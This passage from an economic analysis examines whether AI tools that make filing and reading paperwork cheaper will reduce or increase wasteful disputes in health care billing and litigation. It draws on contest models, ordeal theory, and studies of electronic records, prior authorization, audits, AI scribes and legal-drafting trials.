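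That second exception seems to describe many individual disputes. A $10,000 claim is worth $10,000 however productive the insurer becomes. Suppose the firms in the square-root example start with the same 9 percent in appropriation, but fight over sums that don't grow with output. If production technology doubles and appropriation technology improves by two thirds, as in the third row of the table, the share spent on appropriation falls to 6.4 percent, and output rises by 103 percent instead of 82 percent.

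The paper's own application of the model to lawsuits depends on the same point. A winning plaintiff collects the damages or everything the defendant has, whichever is less, and the result holds when the damages exceed the defendant's wealth. A suit over one hospital bill involves far less than that. But a hospital that treats more patients sends out more bills, and each gives an insurer something to contest. The total in dispute over a year therefore probably grows with the amount of care, and the model applies better to the whole system than to a single claim.

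Insurers also differ from the firms in the model because they mostly defend money instead of taking it. But the result still holds in the 2022 draft when Glode and Ordoñez let the same staff both take from the rival and protect their own firm's output. Each worker then has two uses outside production, which strengthens the incentive to move workers out of production.

Their prediction about pay is less robust. They expect appropriation to raise the pay of skilled workers, because firms compete to hire them for both production and appropriation. In their numerical example, pay rises until appropriation becomes very common, but in the square-root example, appropriation lowers pay at every level. A hospital that blames insurers for nurses' rising pay would need evidence from the labor market, because the model allows pay to move in either direction.

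### Where talented people go

Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, argued that every society has ambitious and inventive people, and that the "rules of the game", which set the rewards for different activities, determine whether they invent things or find ways to capture what others have made. He counted the discovery of an unused legal maneuver as an innovation, as much as a new product. In ancient Rome, respectable wealth came from land, lending and public office, and Romans left much of commerce to freed slaves. Cicero, whom Baumol's source considers an honest governor, came home from his province with 2.2 million sesterces in legitimate profits, when 600,000 a year could pay for a luxurious life. Baumol conceded that such cases hardly "prove" his claim, and they cannot, because ancient Rome differed from more inventive societies in many other ways.

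Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991), in *The Allocation of Talent*, describe three kinds of damage from rent seeking. It uses up labor, and it acts like a tax on producers' profits, which discourages production. It can also draw the most able people away from starting firms and improving technology, which in their model permanently lowers growth. They found that countries where more students studied engineering grew faster, and countries where more studied law grew more slowly. This is weak evidence that lawyers slow growth, because the paper also argues that slow growth makes rent seeking more attractive, so slow growth may partly explain the number of law students. Much legal work also helps people trade and invest.

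Murphy and colleagues assumed for simplicity that the technology of rent seeking never improves. Glode and Ordoñez drop that assumption and let each firm do both kinds of work, instead of having each person choose one career. Their model adds to Baumol's account because technology can change the payoffs even if every law stays the same.

In the earlier paper, Murphy and colleagues also argue that able people prefer work in which they can spread their skill widely. A surgeon can operate for only so many hours a day, but an inventor can sell the same idea to everyone. AI may give an expert in medical appeals similar reach, because software can use that person's knowledge of what persuades insurers to write a million letters. If so, appeals work could attract more talented people even as it employs fewer people. But AI could give an inventive doctor the same reach, and nobody seems to have measured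 whether it draws talent into appeals work.

Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *AI-Enabled Rent-Seeking*, model a market in which AI adds an amount γ to transparency each period and each unit of rent seeking removes δ. Transparency stops changing when the two effects cancel, so long-run rent seeking must equal γ/δ. If γ is 0.02 and δ is 0.1, rent seeking settles at 0.2, and if AI's contribution to transparency doubles, so does rent seeking. This result follows from requiring transparency to stay constant, so it doesn't depend on what rent seeking costs or earns. The formula also has no tax term, yet they conclude in the appendix that a tax lowers long-run rent seeking. In their simulation of fake content on social media, detection and penalties drive rent seeking almost to zero within about 20 rounds. They acknowledge that they lacked data to calibrate the model, and it is of very little use for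 predicting how much paperwork to expect in hospitals or courts.

### Costs that sort applicants

Friction, the time, skill or money that filing takes, can discourage people who have little to gain. All these models leave out that effect and treat the effort of filing as a pure loss. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, use the word "ordeal" for a deadweight loss that people must bear to qualify for a benefit. In their example, one person would gain 100 units of well-being from a benefit and another only 10. If applying takes away 11 units, only the first person applies, and the agency doesn't have to know how much each would gain. They suggest that the tedious procedures in many welfare programs may sort applicants this way.

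The ordeal leaves the first person with 89 units instead of 100, so the case for it depends on what happens to the benefit that the second person no longer claims. Suppose an agency can afford two benefits. If both people apply, the recipients gain 110 units in total. If the ordeal means that two people of the first kind receive the benefits instead, they gain 178. In another of the paper's examples, a limit on what poor recipients may earn makes it less attractive for better-off people to pose as poor, so the government can raise the payment from 1.25 to 1.575. The poor recipients are better off despite the limit. An insurer that saves money through tiresome forms may return some of it in lower premiums, but the procedure doesn't require it to.

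Nichols and Zeckhauser conclude that restrictions of this kind must burden impostors substantially more than the people a program is meant for. They discuss a girl with viral encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain. Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, would cover her care only if she stayed in the hospital, until President Reagan had the rule waived for her. They defend the rule as a general policy because most very sick people want to be in a hospital anyway, so requiring them to stay there is no burden. Appeals follow nearly the opposite pattern, because writing one gets harder the sicker a person is.

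### A filter worth keeping and a barrier worth removing

Suppose a public health service offers free second opinions, each of which takes $150 of a specialist's time. A hundred patients would each gain $500 from one, and 900 would each gain $20. Patients must explain their case in writing to get one, which takes $60 worth of their time, so only the first hundred ask. The service produces a net benefit of $29,000.

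AI then cuts the cost of a request to $5, and all 1,000 patients ask. The first hundred save $55 each, but each of the other 900 receives a $20 benefit at a cost of $155. The net benefit of $29,000 becomes a net loss of $87,000. Just 41 of the low-value requests are enough to cancel everything the first hundred patients save.

Making filing easier has the opposite effect when the new applicants have as much to gain as those who already applied. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses a hundred patients a treatment worth $1,000 to each that costs $400 to provide. For half of them, an appeal takes $100 worth of effort. The other half are very ill or can't understand the insurer's letter, so an appeal would take $1,200 worth of time and help, more than the treatment is worth. Reviewing each appeal costs $100. Fifty patients appeal and win, for a net benefit of $20,000.

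If AI lowers the cost of appealing to $20 for everyone, all hundred appeal and win, and the net benefit is $48,000. Cheap appeals will also attract people with no case. If a hundred such people appeal and lose, their appeals cost $12,000 to draft and review, and the net benefit falls to $36,000. It would take more than 233 of these losing appeals to leave the patients and the insurer together worse off than at the start.

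In both examples, AI makes filing easier and increases the number of filings. The examples differ in why people did not file before. Outcomes reveal more about that difference than a count of filings does. In the second example, the gains from AI offset the losses if about one in six of the additional appeals is justified. To apply that test, a researcher would need the success rate of the appeals that AI adds, not of those that people already file.

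The cost of querying bills also limits how often insurers refuse to pay them. An insurer that pays a reviewer $40 to query a bill won't do so for a 5 percent chance of saving $400, because that chance is worth only $20. If software can send the query for $2, the insurer will send it. A thousand such queries cost the insurer $2,000 and save it about $20,000, which is a transfer from hospitals. If hospitals spend $25 answering each query, or $25,000 in all, the deadweight cost is $27,000. The insurer never had to pay for the answers, but the higher cost of sending queries used to keep them rare.

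### Whom the burdens keep out

Evidence on whether real ordeals select the right people is mixed. In a field experiment by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues with an aid program in Indonesia (discussed by readers of the economics blog Roving Bandit, 2012), aid was better targeted where people had to apply in person than in comparison areas. But when the researchers lengthened the trip to the testing center, fewer people applied and targeting didn't improve. A small hurdle was apparently enough to discourage people who didn't need the money, and extra effort beyond that kept out needy and less needy people alike. By analogy, AI that shortens a thirty-page application might not worsen targeting, but AI that files automatically for everyone might. The analogy is limited, however, because a poor family may find a trip no harder than a rich family does but have much more trouble with the legal language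 in a form.

Eyal and Herlitz, introducing a symposium on the ethics of ordeals, list form-filling alongside travel and long waits as conditions for getting some health services. Some critics reject such conditions even where they sort people accurately, arguing that it is humiliating to make people perform pointless tasks for something they already have a right to. On that view, the savings from accurate sorting don't justify making a patient who was wrongly denied coverage prove determination as well as need.

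If AI makes requests easier to write, waiting may also replace paperwork as the ordeal. Waiting time is already the most common ordeal in health care, according to Zeckhauser's *Strategic Sorting*. If the service in the earlier example has time for only 100 second opinions and receives 1,000 requests, it has to make patients wait or choose among them. If it chose at random, about ten of the 100 opinions would go to the patients with the most to gain. Waiting would discourage some of the patients with less to gain, but it would do the most harm to those whose condition is getting worse.

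## Evidence from earlier technology in hospitals, insurers and courts

Earlier technology also made paperwork easier for hospitals, insurers and courts. Electronic records let doctors fill in a chart with a few clicks, and searchable files let lawyers find a memo without opening boxes. Nearly all the research on these changes covers years before generative AI, so it can't show what AI does, but we can use it to test the models. If the contest model is right, easier filing should have led to more filing. If burdens sort people well, some paperwork should have saved more money than it cost.

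### Electronic records and hospital bills

In 2012 the Center for Public Integrity and the *New York Times* reported that hospitals with electronic records billed Medicare far more than those using paper. Federal officials then warned hospitals against misusing the new systems, according to KFF Health News' *Study: Hospitals Using Electronic Medical Records Not Bilking Medicare*. But hospitals that bought the systems early may have differed in other ways, so the records may not have caused the gap in billing.

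Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha (2014) instead compared changes over time at 393 hospitals that adopted basic electronic records between 2008 and 2010 and 782 similar hospitals that did not. Medicare's payment per stay rose by $849 at the adopters and by $945 at the others, according to MDedge's *EHR use hasn’t sent Medicare payments soaring*. The difference could easily be due to chance. The result was the same among the hospitals most likely to use the records to raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan's *Electronic health records don’t increase Medicare fraud, study finds*. Adler-Milstein and Jha suggested that hospitals had worked hard on their billing codes before they bought the systems.

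Ganju, Atasoy and Pavlou (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Electronic Health Record Systems Increase Medicare Reimbursements*. They studied computerized order entry, which fills charts from default templates and lets doctors copy text from earlier charts, even those of other patients. Hospitals that adopted it reported more complex patients, which raised Medicare payments by an estimated $1 billion a year. Temple University's Fox School (2017) reported that an earlier version of the research found the increase particularly among for-profit hospitals.

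These findings conflict less than they seem to. Medicare paid for roughly ten million hospital stays a year, so $1 billion is about $100 a stay, or $200 if only half the stays were in hospitals with order entry. Adler-Milstein and Jha reported a P value of 0.673, which implies a margin of error of about $450 either way, so their data are consistent with anything from a decrease of about $540 a stay to an increase of about $350. They also studied a different tool, the basic record, which mostly stores what a doctor enters, while order entry supplies some of the text.

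It is harder to tell whether the extra $1 billion was upcoding. Ganju and colleagues found that Medicare's audits reduced the increase, especially where auditors had learned to recognize templates and copied text. This suggests that hospitals recorded some cases as more complex than they were. But Jianjing Lin and Keith Joiner analyzed 3.5 million audits from 2009 to 2015, covering about 70 percent of American hospitals, and found no more overpayments at hospitals with order entry than at those without it. Underpayments were 11.7 percent lower at hospitals with order entry, according to UMass Amherst's *Study of Medicare Claims Finds Electronic Medical Records Boost Hospital Bottom Lines*. Lin and Joiner concluded that the software helped hospitals bill for things they used to miss. Since more complete records also make patients look sicker, both teams could be partly right.

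Audits can miss overbilling, however, because an auditor compares the bill with the chart and never sees the patient. Donald Simborg, who began designing electronic records in the 1960s, told KFF Health News that he had watched doctors use his systems to document things they hadn't done. He blamed hurry and default text, not dishonesty. If a template adds an examination that nobody performed, the bill matches the chart and the auditor finds nothing wrong. Auditors also chose claims they expected to correct, so the audited claims weren't typical.

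Simborg also objected that the 2014 study covered only patients who stayed overnight. Hospitals had used software to maximize those bills for years, he said, while doctors in emergency departments and clinics were only then getting such tools. If he is right, new software raises bills most where the old records left the most out. AI scribes would then be more likely to affect bills for office visits than for hospital stays.

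All these estimates concern what Medicare paid, so they measure a transfer from taxpayers to hospitals. They leave the deadweight cost unknown because they don't count the hours that doctors, coders and auditors spent.

### Coding was already rising

Bills for outpatient visits became more expensive before AI scribes were common. *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, from the health-care analytics company Trilliant Health, gives the share of visits billed at certain higher levels in 2018 and 2023.

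| Setting and billing level | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency departments, level 4 of 5 | 32.5% | 39.6% |
| Urgent care, new patients, level 4 of 5 | 34.0% | 40.6% |
| Doctors' offices, existing patients, level 4 of 5 | 38.5% | 45.0% |

In doctors' offices, the share rose by 6.5 percentage points. If each of those visits moved up from a $100 level to a $130 level, insurers would pay about $195 more per hundred visits, an increase of roughly 2 percent. For hospital stays, Trilliant Health cites an estimate that upcoding added $14.6 billion to payments in 2019, compared with earlier coding practices.

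The outpatient figures don't show why the level 4 share rose. In 2021 the rules for office visits changed to base a visit's level on medical decision-making or total time, and much less on the recorded history and examination. Patients may also have become sicker. Because the level 4 share in doctors' offices grew by an average of 1.3 percentage points a year, a practice that sees a one-point rise in the year after it buys an AI scribe may only be following the general trend.

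### Prior authorization for Medicare drugs

Insurers' checks are easier to study than coding because Medicare often assigns a drug plan at random to low-income members who don't choose one. It pays nearly all of these members' drug costs. One plan may require prior authorization for a drug that another covers without it. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) compared people in the same region and year whose assigned plans differed in this way. Since 91 percent stayed in their assigned plan, differences in their prescriptions probably reflect the authorization rules.

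Requiring authorization reduced the use of a drug by 26.9 percent. About half of the patients who went without the drug took a related one, and the rest took none. In a simulation for 2007 to 2015, these requirements lowered drug spending by $96 per member per year and cost doctors and insurers about $10 in paperwork.

The $10 is less certain than the $96 because the data did not record staff time. Brot and colleagues instead took the cost of a request from earlier research and multiplied it by the number of restricted drugs people used. Even if the true cost were five times as high, the requirements would still save more than they cost in paperwork.

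Whether the authorization requirements left society better off depends on how much patients valued the drugs they went without. Brot and colleagues estimated this from how similar people responded to drug prices. The loss was $55.53 per member per year if authorization screened out the patients who valued the drugs least, and $206.60 if it screened out patients at random. Subtracting these losses from the $86 left after paperwork gives a net gain of about $30 or a net loss of about $120. The estimates of health effects were too imprecise to show which case applied.

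Part of the $96 is also a transfer from drug manufacturers, because authorization mostly applies to expensive patented drugs, which usually sell for far more than they cost to make.

An authorization form gives the insurer facts about the patient, and the effort of filling it in may discourage weak requests. Brot and colleagues cite research on physical therapy in which most of the benefit came from monitoring rather than from the burden of the paperwork. If drug requests are similar, AI that fills in the form accurately could preserve most of the screening and eliminate much of the $10. But if making requests easier brought back about a tenth of the drug spending that authorization prevents, insurers and doctors together would be no better off, although some patients would get useful drugs.

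Insurers might also add paperwork requirements. They applied these to only about 4 percent of prescriptions, which accounted for 20 percent of drug spending. In another simulation, extending the requirements to every drug cost more in added paperwork than it saved. If paperwork cost less, insurers would have less reason to limit the requirements.

### What denied claims cost doctors

In *A Denial a Day Keeps the Doctor Away*, Dunn, Gottlieb and colleagues examined insurers' replies to doctors' bills for more than 80 million visits between 2013 and 2015. Insurers refused to pay at least part of the first claim for 24 percent of Medicaid visits, 6.7 percent of Medicare visits and 4.1 percent of visits with commercial insurance. Doctors resubmitted about a third of the refused Medicaid claims and about 60 percent of the refused Medicare and commercial claims, and gave up on the rest.

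The researchers inferred the cost of a resubmission from which claims doctors pursued, because they couldn't observe it. In their simplified example, resubmissions succeed 20 percent of the time, and an office pursues a $100 claim but not an $80 one. A resubmission must then cost that office between $16 and $20. In their full model, which allows for repeated denials, the estimated average cost is $14 for Medicaid, $10 for Medicare and $17 for commercial insurers, all lower than the $25 that Rediger cites for reworking a claim. The method assumes that offices sensibly weigh the likely payment against the cost, so an office that loses track of its denials would appear to have high costs.

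Doctors were more likely to pursue larger sums, as contest models predict. If resubmitting cost less, they should therefore pursue many small claims too. With a 20 percent chance of success, an office that pays $14 to resubmit a claim should pursue only those above $70. If the cost fell to $1.40, that threshold would fall to $7.

Doctors lost 17.6 percent of the value of a typical Medicaid visit to uncollected payments and the work of trying to collect them, compared with 4.7 percent for Medicare and 2.4 percent for commercial insurance. The Medicaid loss was $12.50 a visit, with $9.75 in uncollected payments and $2.75 in additional billing work. Most of that loss was therefore a transfer from doctors to Medicaid.

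That transfer still did harm by making doctors less willing to treat Medicaid patients. Dunn and colleagues followed doctors who moved between states. When the share of revenue lost to billing problems was ten percentage points higher, the probability of accepting Medicaid patients was 0.8 points lower. Among medical groups with offices in several states, it was 1.5 points lower. These effects are small, but roughly similar in size to the effects of ordinary differences in Medicaid's payment rates. The researchers did not measure how much fraud or unnecessary treatment denials prevent, and they say these benefits could offset the costs.

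### Audits that changed what hospitals did

Medicare also hires private firms to review some hospital bills it has already paid and find payments for unnecessary stays. The firms earn a share of what they correct. In *Monitoring for Waste*, Shi (2023) studied the program's 2011 expansion by comparing neighboring hospitals on opposite sides of the boundary between two firms' territories. When a firm audited one more percentage point of a hospital's admissions, admissions fell by about 2 percent.

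Every dollar Medicare spent on these audits saved it $24–29. There are two estimates because in 2014, hospitals that agreed to drop their appeals got back part of the money the auditors had taken. On the lower estimate, 89 percent of the savings came from stays that hospitals no longer provided, and 11 percent from money the auditors took back. Hospitals spent $178–218 on compliance for every $1,000 that Medicare saved.

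Hospitals' administrative costs jumped in 2011 and fell back within about a year, while admissions stayed low even in 2014 and 2015, when auditing slowed. If most of that spending had gone to answering auditors' letters, costs should have stayed high for as long as the letters came. Some hospitals had bought software that compares a patient's record with the insurer's rules while doctors are still deciding whether to admit.

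To see whether patients suffered, Shi used a rule from 2013 that barred auditors from questioning a stay that spanned two midnights. Someone who reached the emergency department at 12:30 a.m. was less likely to stay for two midnights than someone who came an hour earlier, so admitting the later patient carried a higher risk of an audit. Hospitals admitted fewer of the patients who came after midnight, but that group was no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. Return visits are a rough measure of harm, since people can suffer without going back.

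Dividing the administrative costs by the payments avoided makes the studies easier to compare.

| Check | Administrative cost per $1,000 not paid | Whose costs this includes |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization for Medicare drugs (Brot and colleagues) | about $105 | Doctors and insurers |
| Audits of hospital stays (Shi) | about $210–260 | Hospitals and Medicare |
| Medicaid denials (Dunn and colleagues) | about $280 | Doctors only |
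| Commercial denials (Dunn and colleagues) | about $320 | Doctors only |
| Medicare denials (Dunn and colleagues) | about $480 | Doctors only |

On this evidence, paperwork can save payers much more than it costs, but that doesn't always make it worthwhile for society. Authorization and audits prevented some care, which freed drugs, beds and staff time. Society gains from this only if the care would have been worth less than it cost, which the hospital evidence supports better than the drug evidence does. When an insurer refuses to pay for a visit that has already happened, it frees no such resources, so the billing work is wasted unless the denial discourages bad claims later.

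### Digitized discovery

When one party to a lawsuit requests documents in discovery, its opponent has to search its own files, decide which documents qualify and withhold the confidential ones. The requester can thus impose work on its opponent with little effort of its own. The opponent can retaliate by sending so much irrelevant material that the requester struggles to find what it needs.

Long before computers, lawyers made documents hard for the other side to review. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) retell the story of a firm that printed documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper to make opposing lawyers feel sick. Digitization made it possible to search a million pages for a name, but it also created far more to search, because companies began keeping emails and drafts that might never have existed on paper.

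The available figures suggest that litigation stayed expensive. Curl and colleagues cite an estimate that discovery accounts for a third to a half of litigation costs in cases that use it. Among the 200 largest American companies, average litigation costs per company in cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. A trade association of defense lawyers estimated that parties produced more than a thousand pages for every page shown at trial.

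These numbers are weak evidence about digitization. The 74 percent rise in company costs, about 40 percent after inflation, covers all litigation expenses, not only discovery, and the companies may have faced more or larger suits. They and the defense lawyers also have an interest in making discovery look expensive. There is no earlier figure to compare with the thousand-to-one ratio, and most suits settle before trial, so a document can matter without appearing there. Nobody knows what these suits would have cost with paper files. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is too thin to establish cause and effect.

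It does count against the prediction that cheap search would make litigation cheap, and it fits a contest in which each side can keep adding work better than a form that takes a fixed amount of work. The simplest contest model may even underestimate spending. In a 2017 survey, patent suits over less than $1 million typically cost $500,000 a side, so the parties together spent at least as much as the sum in dispute, while the model predicts half of it. But a patent owner may fight hard over a small sum to deter other infringers, and lawyers who charge by the hour have little reason to limit their work.

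Courts can also increase the volume of discovery. Federal rules require discovery to be proportional to the needs of the case, so when the cost per document falls, a judge may reasonably allow a broader search. That search might reveal more of the truth but use up the savings. The same problem applies to better software for sorting documents, which was already in use before generative AI.

### Mass debt-collection suits

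Creditors and debt collectors filed 1.7 million suits against American consumers in 1993 and about 4 million in 2013, according to figures Curl and colleagues cite. By 2019, these suits made up 37 percent of civil cases in Michigan's district courts. In Texas they more than doubled between 2014 and 2018. More than 70 percent of defendants lose by default because they never respond, even though many of the suits have no merit.

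Technology is a plausible cause of mass debt-collection suits. A collector with a database of unpaid accounts can produce thousands of nearly identical complaints, each for a sum too small to justify several hours of a lawyer's time. Models of entry predict such filings when drafting gets cheaper.

How much of the increase technology explains is unknown. The American population grew by a little over a fifth between 1993 and 2013, which alone would have brought the number of suits to about 2.1 million. The other 1.9 million or so reflect technology together with growth in consumer borrowing, the sale of old debts to specialized collectors and the financial crisis of 2008. Texas filings doubled in four years even though databases and form letters were already decades old by 2014, which is a reason for caution about attributing the increase to technology. Better evidence would come from comparing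 collectors that automated at different times, or courts that introduced electronic filing in different years.

The default rate is more informative than the number of suits, and it roughly fits the contest in which only one side can file cheaply and the other nearly gives up. New York offers defendants a form with boxes to check, so typing isn't what stops them from answering, but one box asks whether they want to invoke "laches", a defense based on the plaintiff's delay. AI that explained the word would probably lead to more answers and more work for judges. It would also stop some collectors from winning suits they ought to lose.

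### When savings lasted

The clearest lasting improvement came from the Medicare audits. Hospitals paid once for software and training, then admitted fewer patients whose stays an auditor would question, which left fewer disputes. In discovery, disputes can continue because a party can answer every production of documents with another request and leave much of the cost to its opponent. Technology therefore seems more likely to keep costs down when it helps people settle a question before anyone files a claim or lawsuit than when it helps them argue about it afterwards. By the same reasoning, an insurer is more likely to keep costs down by showing a doctor its rules before treatment than by denying the bill a month later.

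Debt collectors also kept their savings, but only because most defendants never answered the lawsuits. A steady fall in the cost per case can therefore mean either that disputes have become easier to resolve or that one side has stopped defending itself. Default rates and the share of decisions upheld on independent review help distinguish the two.

Generative AI could differ from earlier technology in ways that both increase and reduce waste. Older software copied, stored and searched documents, but people still wrote most of the arguments, which limited how many either side could send. People also did most of the reading, which accounted for much of the cost of discovery. AI lets each side write more and makes reading less expensive, and none of these episodes shows which effect will be larger.

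## Controlled experiments and simulations with AI tools

Experiments have now tested generative AI on both writing and reading. In most, one person uses the software and researchers measure how long a task takes. In a few, several parties with conflicting interests use it, but only in games and simulations.

### AI scribes and doctors' time

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two AI scribes or to their usual way of writing notes. Over two months, the average time per note fell by 41 seconds among doctors with a scribe called Nabla, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. It fell by 18 seconds among doctors without a scribe, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Nabla therefore saved about 23 seconds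 a note. The other scribe, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, made no measurable difference.

These averages include doctors who rarely turned the software on. Doctors used Nabla in 29.5 percent of visits, so if all the savings came from those visits, it saved about 78 seconds in each. That is closer to the two minutes per appointment in the study GAO cites, which suggests that infrequent use explains part of the gap between that study's estimate and PHTI's two hours a year.

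Doctors in a second trial used their scribe much more. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), 66 volunteers at the University of Wisconsin received a scribe in three waves, in random order, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. The typical clinician used the scribe for about 71 percent of notes and spent about 20 fewer minutes a day on notes.

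In the largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic health systems, 1,809 of whom got access to an AI scribe. Access wasn't randomized. It was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient care, a 10 percent reduction, and with about half an extra visit a week.

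Both figures are relative to the change among clinicians without a scribe. Before statistical adjustment, documentation time fell by about seven minutes among clinicians with a scribe and rose by about seven among the others. Weekly visits fell in both groups, by 1.5 with a scribe and 1.8 without. The estimates assume that the two groups would have followed the same trend if neither had scribes, and their earlier records mostly support this. But at four of the five systems, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, and those who expected to benefit probably signed up first.

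Doctors seem to have spent little of the saved time on extra patients. A doctor with 20 scheduled hours a week would save 40 minutes of writing, and an extra half-visit might take 10 or 15 of those minutes. Total time on the electronic record fell by 13 minutes per eight scheduled hours, which was less than the fall in documentation time, and after-hours work didn't clearly change. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that doctors spent some of the difference checking notes and answering patients' messages.

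AI scribes don't necessarily make notes longer. Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, compared 10,344 emergency visits at Stanford. Doctors used the scribe DAX Copilot in 18 percent of them. After adjustment for how sick the patients were, notes in those visits took 73 seconds less and were about 690 characters shorter. Doctors decided when to use the scribe and often chose simpler cases, which may explain part of both differences. Still, the result counts against the assumption that easier writing always produces more text. A doctor writing a note has no opponent yet, so the contest model's main reason for writing more is weak at that stage.

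### Burnout and costs

Doctors who use AI scribes report less burnout and exhaustion, even where the scribes save little time. In the Los Angeles trial, burnout scores improved by about 7 percent relative to the control group with each of the two scribes, although one saved no measurable time. In Wisconsin, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56 to 35 percent. In a survey of 263 clinicians, *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent after 30 days, but the survey had no comparison group.

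Clinicians in all these studies knew whether they had a scribe, and hoping for one may have influenced their answers. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review that pools such studies, finds that the next clinic to adopt a scribe could plausibly see no improvement in burnout. In Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the five-system study, said the time savings were unlikely to fully explain the changes in burnout found in earlier studies. Wisconsin clinicians told interviewers that they could concentrate on the patient and felt less mental strain, which benefits them and probably their patients but doesn't lower anyone's costs.

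Evidence on costs is thinner. The five-system study estimated that each clinician with an AI scribe brought in an extra $167 a month in visit revenue, but that is income for the hospital, not a saving, and the estimate excludes the price of the software. The best sign of a saving comes from Wisconsin, where the number of clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35 and spending on them fell by $4.4 million, or about $20,000 for each clinician who gave one up. These figures come from the health system's wider rollout, not the trial, so there was no control group to show what would have happened anyway.

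Replacing a human scribe with an AI one can also shift work back to doctors. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, another review, describes a pilot in one emergency department where doctors spent 4.3 minutes on an adult patient's note with an AI scribe, compared with 1.8 minutes with a human scribe.

The Wisconsin researchers also found some evidence that AI can prevent errors. Professional coders scored how well the diagnoses on each bill matched the note. The average score was 6.9 out of 10 for notes written with the scribe and 5.9 for those written without it. Better matches could prevent some denials, although the researchers didn't track what insurers did with the bills.

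### Writing and reading legal documents

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trial with 127 law students, who did most of the work in October 2024. The six assignments were an email to a client, a legal memo, a nondisclosure agreement, a motion to combine cases, an analysis of a complaint and a letter arguing about a noncompete clause. Each student did two without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before it answers. The graders didn't know which tool, if any, a student had used, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*.

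LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports that students finished five of six assignments 12 to 28 percent faster with o1-preview and 14 to 37 percent faster with Vincent AI. Quality scores rose in four assignments, by 10 to 28 percent with o1-preview and 8 to 15 percent with Vincent AI. Scores didn't improve for the nondisclosure agreement, the only contract in the set. Both programs are now two years old, and later ones can draft more with less help, so these figures probably understate how much time lawyers can save today.

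Most of the improvement was in clarity, organization and professionalism, although o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three assignments. Neither o1-preview nor Vincent AI consistently made the work more accurate. Students' work contained 11 invented facts or sources with o1-preview, three with Vincent AI and four without AI. Clearer, better-organized writing may make a letter quicker to read, but it may also help a weak case win.

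About 100 Minnesota law students took part in a newer trial, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. Half of the design tested whether early help from AI harmed later work without it. The University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports that students who had used AI at the start did better afterwards on their own. At the end, everyone revised a memo with AI. Weaker memos tended to improve and some of the stronger ones got worse, which raises the possibility that AI hides differences in quality.

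If that pattern is real, a judge would learn less from how well a brief is written. But grades are partly luck, so the best memos would tend to score lower the second time and the worst ones higher, even if AI had no effect. No group revised without AI, so the trial can't separate the effect of AI from luck.

AI can also speed up reading. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues found in *Building a Better Lawyer* that AI highlighting cut the time for a legal task by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries made no difference. Readers who had both saved less time than those who had only highlighting.

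Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested AI on an adjudicator's actual work. When a debtor in Los Angeles doesn't answer a lawsuit, court attorneys spend an average of four minutes checking the collector's file of about 55 pages against more than a dozen legal requirements. They reexamined 188 cases that collectors had won by default. In 4 percent, defects should have prevented the judgment, and in 10 percent the court should have awarded less.

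They then built a program that checks each requirement and links its answer to the relevant passage. In a trial with 66 law students, those with the program were 25.9 percent faster and 6.0 percent more accurate. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a real court, because it used real files and court staff helped design the program. But the students had more time per case than the attorneys do. An attorney with four minutes might gain more from the program, or might accept its mistakes without checking. The debtors also hadn't responded in these cases, so there was no opposing side to file more documents in reply.

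If the trial results held in the earlier $10,000 dispute, AI could produce either a saving or a loss. Suppose AI cuts the cost of writing a document by 37 percent, the largest time saving in the drafting trial, and the cost of reading it by 25.9 percent. Writing then costs $63 instead of $100, and reading costs $14.80 instead of $20.

| | Documents | Writing | Reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
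| No AI | 50 | $5,000 | $1,000 | $6,000 |
| AI for everyone, same number of documents | 50 | $3,150 | $740 | $3,890 |
| AI for everyone, open contest | 79 | $5,000 | $1,180 | $6,180 |
| AI for the parties only, open contest | 79 | $5,000 | $1,590 | $6,590 |

When everyone has AI, the total falls by 35 percent if the parties file as many documents as before, and rises by 3 percent if they respond as the contest model predicts. The trials can't show which outcome is more likely, because the researchers decided how many documents each student would write or read.

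### When the opponent has AI too

In a randomized trial, researchers compare people who have a tool with people who don't, and attribute the difference in results to the tool. This works if one person's tool doesn't affect another person's results. That assumption is reasonable when measuring the time doctors spend on notes, because one doctor's AI scribe doesn't slow down another doctor. It fails in a dispute, because the parties react to each other.

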